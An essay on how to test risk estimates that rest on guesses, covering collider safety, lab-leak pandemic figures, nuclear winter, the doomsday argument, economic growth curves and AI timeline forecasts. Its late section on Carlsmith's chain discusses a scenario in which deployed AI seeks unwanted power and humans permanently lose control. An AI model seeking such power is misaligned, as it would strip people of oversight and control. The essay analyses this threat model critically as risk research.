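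The harder number to estimate is P(X|¬A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. An error in the proof that a bridge is safe doesn't weaken the bridge, so it returns us roughly to what we would have believed without the proof. If someone would have put the risk at one in a million without the report, and thinks the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, they should add only one in a billion for the possible flaw. The formula therefore gives a good reason to distrust the original estimate of one in a billion, but the replacement estimate of one in a million is an illustration with no data behind it.

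### Errors of theory, model and calculation

Risk analysts usually distinguish *parameter uncertainty*, which is doubt about the values put into a model, from *structural uncertainty*, which is doubt about whether the model has the right form. Neither covers a slip in the arithmetic. Ord and colleagues prefer to ask whether the background theory is adequate (T), whether the model built from it is adequate (M), and whether the calculations are correct (C):

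P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

If these probabilities are 99.9%, 99% and 99%, the argument has about a 2% chance of being flawed. "Adequate" means accurate enough for the question. Newton's theory of gravity is adequate for predicting most asteroid orbits, even though it is not exactly right.

A model's result can be wrong because of a calculation error. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. From this, Ord and colleagues suggest 1 in 1,000 as a reasonable estimate of the chance that a risk analyst makes a mistake in any one simple calculation. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

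In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. They understood the relevant physics, but their model of the explosion left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7.

In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's loss of heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory left out the heat that radioactivity produces inside the planet, which nobody then knew about. Better measurements of the quantities in his model would not have revealed the omission.

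### The collider case

Ord and colleagues apply their formula to particle colliders, which some critics feared could destroy the Earth. One safety study of an American collider put the risk from a hypothetical form of matter below 2 in a billion per year. If each of the study's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the study reported.

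They also point to an actual flaw. The collider had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the safety case ignored observation selection effects. If Thomas is right about those effects, though, this omission was not a mistake. The history of the black hole scenario is a better example. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, describes how the safety argument changed:

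- In 1999 physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole.
- In 2001 two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), then under construction near Geneva, could.
- In 2003 a report for CERN, the laboratory building it, argued that any such black hole would evaporate at once.
- In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of evaporation questioned it, and CERN commissioned new work.
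- In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published a more elaborate argument.

Although the 1999 argument was mistaken and CERN stopped relying on the 2003 one, neither fact shows that the LHC was dangerous. But Johnson's account suggests that the chance of a flaw in such an argument was well above 1 in 10,000, even when excellent physicists made it. He also notes that a CERN physicist who had worked on a safety report later called such reviews a "foregone conclusion".

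The 2008 argument had the advantage of using several lines of reasoning. Giddings and Mangano argued that black holes would evaporate, and that if they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made similar charged black holes, which the Earth would have trapped long ago. They also calculated that if both arguments failed, a black hole would either grow too slowly to matter, or such black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this approach because a catastrophe would require several arguments to fail together.

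Ord and colleagues found the safety argument insufficient. Suppose society would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths. With the 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability of destroying the Earth would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw in the argument were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume this without a further argument. Most physicists would probably have put the chance of disaster far below 0.15% before seeing the safety argument, so the two sides disagree mainly about how likely disaster is when that argument is set aside.

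This way of thinking doesn't forbid every action that can't be proved safe. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, but Ord and colleagues answer that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. A collider does have a proposed mechanism. The formula can't determine whether that mechanism is plausible enough to break the balance, so somebody has to judge.

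They also admit that their argument could be flawed. If there is a 90% chance that the report's estimate of one in a billion is right, and a 10% chance that the correct figure is one in a million, the combined estimate is about one in 10 million, or roughly 100 times the report's figure.

### Four tests

The formula gives a reason to check a model, and the checks are best done in this order:

1. Vary the inputs across the range that informed people would accept, and see which ones move the answer.
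2. Vary the structure, by adding a process that the model leaves out or by using a different kind of model.
3. Compare the model's predictions with data that nobody used to build or adjust it.
4. Ask whether the result, or most of it, was assumed at the start.

The tests are listed roughly from easiest to hardest. Anyone with a spreadsheet can change an input, while a second climate model may take years to build. The third test can't use data on extinction itself, but Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a model correctly predicts smaller and more common disasters. Comparing the asteroid models with fireball counts was a check of this kind.

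### Changing the inputs: laboratory accidents

The two estimates of the pandemic risk from influenza research that Beard and colleagues compared are an extreme example of the first test. Both use the same simple model:

P(pandemic) = P(a worker is infected) × P(the infection spreads widely, given that)

*Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimates the risk of a laboratory starting a pandemic by multiplying two probabilities. The first, the chance that a laboratory worker is infected, comes from American records of 4 infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2% per laboratory each year. The second, the chance that such an infection spreads widely, comes from simulations and simple models, which give a range of 5% to 60%. The resulting risk is roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory each year.

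Ron Fouchier, who does this kind of research, started from the same records and adjusted them for the precautions in his own laboratory. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, Fouchier (2015) puts the chance of an infection at about one in a million a year, and the chance that it spreads at no more than 30 in a million. Multiplying the two gives a chance of at most 3 × 10⁻¹¹ a year, or at most one infection that spreads every 33 billion years.

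Overall, the first estimate is about 40 million times the second. The difference can be split into eight factors:

| Change made by Fouchier | Lowers the risk by a factor of | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only infections with viruses | 4 | There were none, which he treats as fewer than one |
| Counts risk per person, for a staff of 10 | 3.4 | The laboratories in the records averaged 34 people |
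| Better equipment and training | 10 | Assumed |
| Vaccination prevents infection | 2.9 | 65% effectiveness in general use |
| Early drug treatment prevents infection | 5 | 80% effectiveness in studies |
| Infected workers shed less virus | 100 | Assumed, citing earlier studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | About 100 contacts reduced to one at most |
| The virus spreads less well in people | 2 | Assumed, citing animal experiments |

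The three round numbers, 10, 100 and 100, account for a factor of 100,000. Without them, the estimates would differ by a factor of about 400.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, call the factor of 10 arbitrary and say that no data support the 100 for quarantine. From clinical studies, they think vaccination and drugs would make an infected worker 5 to 8 times less infectious, rather than 100 times. They also accuse Fouchier of double counting, because many workers in the original records already had vaccines and prompt treatment. And if nobody has seen an event in n years, they say, the 95% upper bound on its yearly rate is about 3 ÷ n, not 1 ÷ n. (For 80 years without a nuclear attack, this rule gives 3.75%, close to the 3.7% calculated earlier.)

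Their most important objection is that several precautions can fail together. Quarantine and drugs help only if somebody notices the exposure. Suppose the two hundredfold reductions work perfectly in nine cases out of ten, and neither works in the tenth because nobody noticed. The average risk is then

0.9 × (1 ÷ 10,000) + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.1

of what it would be without them. The precautions reduce the risk tenfold, not ten-thousandfold. Multiplying the two reductions assumes that they fail independently, so this is partly an error of structure, even though it looks like a dispute about inputs.

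Fouchier also has a reasonable answer. Lynn Klotz made a similar criticism in *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape* (2015), comparing Fouchier's infection rate of one in a million with two in a thousand for ordinary laboratories. Fouchier replied (2015) that Klotz had not justified any other adjustment for the precautions. Leaving a precaution out of the calculation amounts to assuming that it does nothing, which is probably also wrong. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that a full assessment should give some credit for the extra precautions.

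Their own estimate also depends heavily on its inputs. A second set of records, from a US government institute, showed 3 infections in 634,500 hours of work, a rate of about 1% per full-time worker each year. For a laboratory with ten full-time workers, this rate would make the pandemic risk about 50 times higher than their first estimate.

The 2014 paper also appears to contain a calculation error. Lipsitch and Inglesby multiply a world population of 7 billion by an infection rate of 24% to 38% and a death rate of 1% to 60%, and give the result as 2 million to 1.4 billion deaths. The lowest inputs give about 17 million, and the highest about 1.6 billion. Their later figure of 2,000 expected deaths a year fits the 17 million, so the "2 million" is probably a misprint. Daniel Rozell repeated the 2 million figure in a passage quoted in *Gain-of-Function Research*, a later review of the ethics.

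The formula for flawed arguments can combine the two estimates. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that Fouchier's reasoning is unsound, and that if it is unsound, the true risk is 0.01% a year, the bottom of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. The second term alone is then one in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times his highest estimate. Here P(X|¬A) is based on some data, because it comes from a rival calculation.

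A more detailed assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, cited in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, put the yearly risk of an accidental pandemic from such research at 0.002% to 0.1% for the whole United States. The top of this range is no higher than the top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range for a single laboratory. But at Fouchier's highest rate, it would take more than 600,000 laboratories to reach even Gryphon's lowest estimate. His figure is therefore harder to believe than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, though the precautions he lists may well make his laboratory safer than average. None of these estimates gives the chance that a pandemic would kill everybody.

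### Changing the structure: nuclear winter

Since the 1980s, scientists have warned that burning cities in a nuclear war could send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years and cool the Earth's surface. The US Congress asked for a review of the evidence. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which included no new modelling, traces the argument from the choice of targets through fires, smoke and climate to harvests and society.

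According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025), existing studies largely agree that a large amount of soot in the upper atmosphere would cause substantial global cooling, but they disagree about whether that much soot would get there.

The disagreement comes partly from how the models treat water vapour. Researchers at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated smoke rising in dry air and found little risk of a nuclear winter. Other researchers later added moisture, which releases heat as it condenses, and found that smoke plumes from firestorms need this heat to reach the stratosphere. Adjusting the dry model's inputs could not have revealed this, because the model left out condensation. But moisture can also produce rain that removes soot, and the National Academies list this removal as a major unknown.

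The amount of smoke the fires would produce is uncertain. Modern cities contain different materials from those that burned in the Second World War, and nobody knows how well rubble burns compared with standing buildings. The amount also depends on the size of the war. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than exist today. The committee's largest scenario has 2,000, assuming each side would use about half its stockpile.

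Many climate studies avoid these questions by starting with the soot already in the stratosphere. Piacente (2026), in *Un conflicto nuclear en la frontera entre Ucrania y Rusia podría alterar*, describes a recent University of Exeter simulation of a limited nuclear war on the border between Ukraine and Russia. In the first year, the northern hemisphere cools by about 1°C on average, with drops of up to 5°C in Russia and 4°C in the United States, and the disruption lasts about six years. The simulation begins with 5 million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere, as do other studies of limited wars, so that their results can be compared. In several of these studies, the figure comes from assuming that fires release 6.25 million tonnes and rain removes a fifth of it.

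The fourth test therefore gives a mixed result. The climate model calculates the cooling from the soot, but the amount of soot is assumed. If ten studies start with 5 million tonnes of soot and find similar cooling, their agreement supports the climate calculation but not the assumed amount of soot.

The climate step also does better on the third test, because researchers can compare climate models with weather records and with the cooling after volcanic eruptions. The National Academies call the ability to simulate the climate relatively robust, and say that understanding of fires, ecosystems and society is substantially weaker. Even within the climate step, though, predictions of how the oceans would respond rely on a single model. For smoke, there is some evidence that intense fires can push material into the lower stratosphere, but past city fires may be poor guides to modern ones.

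The committee recommends a series of comparison projects in which different groups run their models with the same inputs. If two groups start with the same soot and get different cooling, the difference must come from their climate models. A low and a high value from each stage would then be used as inputs to the next. Averaging today's published temperatures would be much less useful, because it would mix disagreements about war, fire and climate into one number.

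Ross points out that researchers at universities and civilian agencies have mostly found severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons have mostly doubted it. He thinks institutional interests explain much of this, since the prospect of nuclear winter weakens the case for being able to strike first. He may be right, and that is a good reason to check which assumptions each group chose, but it doesn't settle physical questions such as how high smoke rises. A United Nations panel is due to publish its own study in 2027.

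### From a colder climate to human extinction

A climate model outputs temperatures, rainfall and sunlight. To estimate a death toll from these, researchers need a crop model and assumptions about food stocks, trade and what people would eat instead. To conclude that humans would go extinct, they also need a reason why nobody would survive anywhere.

Estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range from none to the entire population of the Earth, according to the announcement of the *Drell Lecture 2026* at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. The speaker, the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon, estimates that the explosions would kill perhaps hundreds of millions of people. He thinks environmental changes and the breakdown of society could kill ten times as many, approaching the world's population, but that these deaths are difficult to predict.

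A death toll "approaching the world's population" is still very different from extinction. If a war killed 99% of 8 billion people, 80 million would survive, about as many as live in Germany. The more than 5 billion deaths quoted at the beginning would leave nearly 3 billion people alive. Those survivors might later die out, but showing that would require a separate argument, with evidence about food, disease and isolated communities.

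Toon also compares nuclear winter to the asteroid impact 66 million years ago, which he describes as physically similar but more extreme. That impact killed about 75% of known species. The comparison supports the claim that darkness and cold can cause mass extinction, but it doesn't show that a smaller amount of soot would wipe out humans, who can store grain, catch fish and move to warmer places.

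The argument from nuclear war to extinction therefore needs at least three labels. The cooling from a given amount of soot is a well-tested model result. The amount of soot is also a model result, but it depends on disputed models of fire and smoke. The claim that nobody would survive is speculation unless somebody provides evidence for it, however good the climate model is. The committee's review can't provide that evidence, because it doesn't connect particular wars to particular outcomes and didn't cover fallout.

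### The doomsday argument

Unlike a climate model, the doomsday argument uses almost no data. The version developed by the astrophysicist Richard Gott uses only one measurement, how long humanity has existed.

His assumption that the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in human history gives a 2.5% chance that humanity has less than 5,100 years left (200,000 ÷ 39), the figure given earlier. It also gives a 2.5% chance that the present falls in the first fortieth of human history, in which case the future would be at least 39 times as long as the past, or 7.8 million years. So, on this assumption, we can be 95% confident that humanity will last between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years more.

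The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends entirely on the assumption about where the present falls. That assumption contains a strong claim about how long species last, though it may look modest because it treats the present as nothing special. It implies that the chance that humanity's total lifespan is more than n times its present age is exactly 1/n. The same result follows from treating the present as a random moment in human history and starting with equal confidence in every doubling of the lifespan, so that 200,000 to 400,000 years is as likely as 400,000 to 800,000. Someone who started with different beliefs about the lifespan would get a different interval from the same data.

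Critics reject the assumption because we usually know more about something than its age. Gott's rule gives a healthy week-old baby a 97.5% chance of dying within 273 days, and a 90-year-old woman an even chance of living to 180. A defender can limit the rule to cases where we know only the age, which excludes these examples because we know a great deal about human lifespans. But that limit also excludes humanity, because we know something about the survival of species and about nuclear weapons.

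Gott's rule can give the wrong answer when the risk of extinction is constant. If the risk were 1 in a million every year, the chance of extinction in the next 5,100 years would be about 0.5%, whether the species was 10,000 or 10 million years old. Gott's rule would give 2.5% for a species of our age and a much higher figure for a younger one.

The answer also depends on what one counts, and that choice is not based on evidence about any particular danger. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, 2 million years ago, raises the lower limit from 5,100 years to about 51,000. Other versions use a person's place among all the humans who will ever be born. If 100 billion people have been born so far and births continue at 130 million a year, the chance that humanity ends within the next century is about 0.05% when counting years and more than 11% when counting births.

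Beard and colleagues think such arguments have some limited use as a source of priors. They point out that priors matter more than usual for extinction because evidence is scarce. That is also a reason to be cautious with this prior, which changes more than 200-fold when one counts people instead of years.

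## Testing calculations whose inputs are guesses: AI timelines and AI takeover

The doomsday argument is easy to examine because it depends on a single doubtful assumption, but a forecast about AI may have a dozen or more inputs, many of them judgements expressed as numbers.

As with the laboratory estimates, trying the lowest and highest plausible values of each input shows which inputs matter. Suppose a town of 20,000 people doubles every 20 years, and a planner wants to know when it will reach 80,000. It will take 40 years. If the town really has 22,000 people, it will take 37 years. If the doubling time could be anywhere from 10 to 40 years, it could take anywhere from 20 to 80. The planner should therefore study the doubling time before she recounts the residents. She should also ask whether the town will keep doubling at all, because varying the inputs doesn't test that assumption.

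### Roodman's curve for the world economy

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted a curve to world output, the value of everything people produce in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The economy has tended to grow faster as it got larger, and his best-fitting curve reaches infinity around 2047. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, but he thinks that if the long-term pattern continues, there will be another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI.

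The output series starts with a reconstructed figure of $1.6 billion for 10,000 BCE, in 1990 dollars. It comes from multiplying 4 million people by $400 each, a standard estimate of bare subsistence. Most people lived close to subsistence until 1800, so the early output figures depend mainly on population estimates, many of which are guesses. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled a widely used population atlas, joked that they had "not often" pulled their numbers out of the sky.

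Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced the sources of an influential earlier data series by the economist Michael Kremer. As far as he could tell, its figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE came from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades before. The best-grounded archaeological datasets he examined were at least weakly in tension with steady acceleration. He thinks a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

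A modest error in the early population data can reverse the growth trend. If the population was 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500, growth sped up from 0.037% a year before AD 1 to 0.061% after it. If the population in AD 1 was instead 255 million, growth slowed from 0.042% to 0.034%.

In the discussion of Garfinkel's work, AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are probably too noisy to use. But he pointed out that dropping them also removes some of the evidence against continuous acceleration. A model with several separate growth periods also has more adjustable parameters, so it should fit the data better whether or not it is true.

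**The curve.** Roodman's equation, without its random shocks, is

growth rate = s × y^B

where y is output and s is a constant. If B is 0, the economy grows at a fixed rate for ever. If B is above 0, growth quickens as output rises, and output reaches infinity after 1 ÷ (B × current growth rate) years. Roodman replied in the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, when the important question is whether it is above 0. His own estimate is about 0.55.

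World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, or grew about 3.7% a year. At that rate, with the exponent B at 0.55, projected output becomes infinite around 2069. A date of 2047 would require 2019 growth of about 6.5% with the same exponent. At the actual growth rate, the date is 2046 if B is 1 and close to 2300 if B is 0.1. The date therefore depends most on B, and the estimate of B depends partly on the early data.

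Theory also gives a reason to expect B to be above 0. In a simple example, one unit each of labour, machines, skills and technology produces one unit of output. If the first three double, output should double, and if technology doubles as well, output quadruples. With four times as much to invest, each input can then rise by 4 units instead of 1, from 2 to 6, and output grows ninefold. Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this acceleration by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, so its forecast of steady growth also comes from an assumption.

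Roodman tested his model on data he had held back. When he fitted it to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of its forecasts. The 1870 and 1913 figures were also surprisingly high, and those since 1990 have been low. If the model were correct, its errors would be scattered evenly.

Extrapolated from 2019, the fitted model gives a 1 in 10⁶⁹ chance that output never explodes. This figure allows for random shocks, but not for error in the fitted parameters or the chance that the curve has the wrong form. Under the formula for flawed arguments, even a tiny chance that the form is wrong would outweigh it.

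In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues extended a similar curve for world population and got infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, apparently as a joke. That date has now passed. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since roughly halved. This matters for Roodman's curve too because, according to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the most plausible theories have diminishing returns to research, and growth accelerates in them if more output leads to more people. In most of the world, richer people now have fewer children, so the old pattern can resume only if something else replaces population growth. AI might, but the economic history of the past 12,000 years contains no evidence on whether it would.

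Roodman himself told Garfinkel that growth may have accelerated in episodes that may all be over. He also noted that the data are so bad that sophisticated mathematics may not give more insight than informal debate. The year 2047 is the output of one curve, and the series is best treated as a reason to take a wide range of futures seriously.

### The AI 2027 timeline model

*AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, and government policy determines whether it then kills everyone. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with a co-author, explains that the timing was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when the writing began. By publication, 2027 was no longer any author's median.

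An appendix models when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. The simpler of its two methods uses *time horizons*, which the research organisation METR measures. Here, a time horizon of one hour means that an AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model starts with a 15-minute horizon in 2025 and a first doubling time of 4.5 months. The forecasters gave about 40% probability to the doubling time staying constant and about 40% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. They disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder needs.

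titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, worked out what the shrinking doubling time implies. The total time for n doublings is

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

which never exceeds 45 months, however large n is. With a working year of 2,000 hours, the two forecasters' requirements give these waiting times:

| Time horizon required | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
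|---|---|---|
| 1.5 working months | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 working years | 73 months | 37 months |

Making the requirement 80 times as long adds more than two years on the steady curve but only about eight months on the other curve. The starting point matters just as little. A Reddit user changed it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation still gave a median arrival date of 2035. The test of extremes usually reveals an input with too much influence, but here it revealed one with far too little, because the shape of the curve had largely determined the answer.

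The forecasters had fixed the 10% with no allowance for uncertainty, and titotal found their reasons for this kind of curve weak. He also drew two three-parameter curves that fit METR's 11 data points about equally well. By 2030, one reaches an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. With six curves and a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the data, he could forecast a superhuman coder in less than a year, in ten years or never.

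The forecasters' write-up of their preferred method presented a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, but the simulation instead used dates the forecasters had entered themselves. Eli Lifland, a co-author, said the curve had informed these dates.

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal $500 for finding errors, withdrew one argument and agreed that a graph they had publicised did not represent the model. They still thought superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and defended adjusting estimates by intuition where data are missing. Lifland also defended the shape of the curve, arguing that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably much easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks. titotal answered that, on the curve, AI eventually goes from 1,000-year to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks, and asked what could change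 so much in that time.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. That objection is fair, since a forecast that a trend will change can't just repeat the trend. One commenter who defended the scenario described the timeline model as a check that its makers' beliefs did not contradict reasonable assumptions, not as the source of those beliefs. This reading seems right, because the important inputs are elicited probabilities. The model's output therefore shouldn't count as evidence separate from its makers' judgement.

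### Later versions and the events of 2026

The group later replaced the 2025 model with the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses eight. It warns that one parameter of the larger model, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, can move the arrival of an "automated coder" from 2028 to 2049. The disputed curve was still deciding the answer. (An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, so its dates aren't directly comparable with those for a superhuman coder.)

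Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and to November 2027 in August. The August version, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also offers a much simpler calculation. It starts from how many times faster AI makes programmers today, and assumes that the excess over 1 doubles at regular intervals. With Kokotajlo's inputs of 2 times today, 20 times for an automated coder and a doubling time of 5 months, the wait is

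5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

or until May 2028. Anyone can now apply the test of extremes. Some of the alternative values below come from the August update, while the 10-month doubling time and the requirement of 10 times are only illustrations:

| Input | Kokotajlo's value | Alternatives | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-up today | 2 times | 4 or 1.04 times | September 2027 or spring 2030 |
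| Doubling time | 5 months | 3.5 or 10 months | November 2027 or early 2030 |
| Speed-up required | 20 times | 10 or 32 times | December 2027 or September 2028 |

The most influential input in this table is how much AI currently speeds up programmers. A METR study found speed-ups of 1.04 to 1.2 times, but METR thinks these are too low, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Staff at the AI company Anthropic reported an average of 4 times in a survey, but employees probably overestimate. Better measurements could therefore narrow this forecast considerably, though the same can't be said of the parameter that moved the date to 2049.

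*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress on measurable quantities in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace AI 2027 predicted, a figure later revised to about 75%. In August the group's estimate was 70–90%.

The newest version, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), is much more dramatic. It starts from a METR estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues infer that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put progress five months ahead of the scenario. They now think an AI that could replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

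Three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a factor of 1.7 by November below 4%. In August its three methods had agreed closely on dates for an automated coder, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The surprise suggests this agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed.

The factor of 1.7 also depends on uncertain inputs. It matches 2^0.8, which uses the 80% share of the acceleration as an exponent, and the 80% is itself a guess. METR would not be surprised by an overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and the same calculation turns that range into 1.2 to 2.4. METR's estimate is still a strong reason to expect faster progress, but it concerns a single company, and "five months ahead" is more precise than these inputs justify.

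### Carlsmith's chain

Even if we knew exactly when human-level AI would arrive, we still wouldn't know whether people would lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about models that estimate the computing power needed for such AI by comparing it with the brain, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the foundation where Roodman worked, tried to cover the whole path to an AI takeover by 2070. He split it into six steps and estimated the probability of each, given the ones before:

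0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051

The multiplication is correct, and he reported the result as about 5%. All six inputs are elicited probabilities. The table gives an illustrative range for each step, and the total when only that step changes:

| Step | Carlsmith | Range | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers can afford to build very capable AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% | 30–98% | 2.4–7.7% |
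| They have good reasons to use it | 80% | 60–95% | 3.9–6.1% |
| AI that never seeks unwanted power is much harder to make than AI that only looks good enough | 40% | 5–90% | 0.6–11.6% |
| AI in use seeks such power and does over a trillion dollars' worth of harm | 65% | 30–95% | 2.4–7.5% |
| Humans lose control for good | 40% | 2–90% | 0.3–11.6% |
| This outcome counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 70–100% | 3.8–5.4% |

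When inputs are multiplied together, each one's influence on the result depends on the ratio between its highest and lowest values. The steps about safe design and permanent loss of control matter most, since people disagree about them by the largest factors. The result ranges from about 1 in 26,000, with every step at its lowest value, to 72%, with every step at its highest. Unlike the others, the last step depends partly on what one values.

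Multiplying guessed probabilities can make a risk look too small. titotal recalls that the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination in 2015. Silver had assumed a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, which comes to 1.6%. But a candidate who survives the early stages has shown that he is stronger than expected, so his chances in the later ones should rise. Carlsmith rightly makes each probability conditional on the earlier steps, but such probabilities are hard to estimate. Judging the fifth step requires imagining a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars' worth of harm. That might mean AI is harder to control than people had thought, or it might frighten governments into acting.

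The chain also assigns no risk to the case where safe AI is fairly easy to make but a careless developer doesn't bother. If that case carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, it would add 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.10, or about 3 percentage points. The chain leaves out people who deliberately use obedient AI to cause a catastrophe, so its total isn't an upper limit on the risk from AI.

Guesses can also make the final probability of a multi-step forecast too high. titotal describes a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and thinks it would be arrogant to put the chance of a Yellowstone super-eruption in the next 50 years below 5%. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%. Someone equally unsure whether AI could permanently overpower humanity might write 40% for the same reason. If a forecaster doubles the estimates for three steps out of modesty, the final probability is eight times too high.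 titotal doesn't reject splitting forecasts into stages, because an outcome that needs several difficult steps is less likely than one that needs a single step.

By 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The new figure doesn't show which of the six judgements changed, so readers can't check the revision as easily as the original estimate.

The evidence from 2026 bears mainly on the first two steps. If METR's estimate is right, the probability of very capable systems before 2070 is well above 65%. Anthropic's use of AI in its own research shows how strong the incentives are. But even if both steps were certain, multiplying Carlsmith's remaining numbers would give only 9.9%. A much higher or lower figure needs evidence about the later steps. Experiments on today's models can inform the step about safe design, though someone still has to judge whether the findings apply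 to more capable systems. There are no past cases to count for the claim that humans would never regain control.

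## Judging a speculation

Some arguments about extinction end with a claim that has no known evidence behind it, such as that nobody would survive a nuclear winter. Labelling the claim as speculation is honest, but readers still won't know how to treat it. Scientists use the word as an insult, but they also need speculation to find new things to test.

### What counts as speculation

The philosopher Peter Achinstein defines speculating as introducing an assumption to explain or predict something without knowing that there is evidence for the assumption. He counts a fact as evidence for a claim only if the fact makes it more likely than not that some explanation connects the two. Suppose a discovery raises the chance that a certain virus could start a pandemic from 1% to 10%. Many statisticians would call the discovery evidence, but by Achinstein's standard the claim is still speculation.

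Schindler, in a review of Achinstein's *Speculation*, objects that whether somebody is speculating shouldn't depend on a philosopher's choice of threshold. He also thinks the definition covers too much, because Achinstein counts even Newton's law of gravitation as a speculation. His third objection is that the definition depends on what the speaker knows. Under it, somebody who has never looked at the evidence for man-made climate change would be speculating about it, whereas Schindler would call that person ignorant. Anyone assessing an argument about risk can easily avoid this last problem by asking what specialists know instead.

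In another review of *Speculation*, Haufe (2019) complains that Achinstein counts as speculation even assumptions that nobody believes, such as the imaginary fluid that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell used to work out the mathematics of electric and magnetic fields. Haufe compares looking for evidence of the fluid to looking for evidence that Hamlet was of noble birth. He adds that almost any philosophical thesis would also count as speculation.

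Achinstein thinks the merit of a speculation depends on the speaker's aims and situation, but Schindler finds him unclear about the standards. The philosophers Adrian Currie and Kim Sterelny are more specific, calling a speculation *idle* if it doesn't direct further inquiry and *productive* if researchers use it to build rival scenarios and look for evidence that favours one of them. Suppose fossils show that a plant-eating animal died out around the time grassland replaced forest. A palaeontologist might guess that it couldn't live on grass. She can check this guess by examining its teeth, which may show what it ate.

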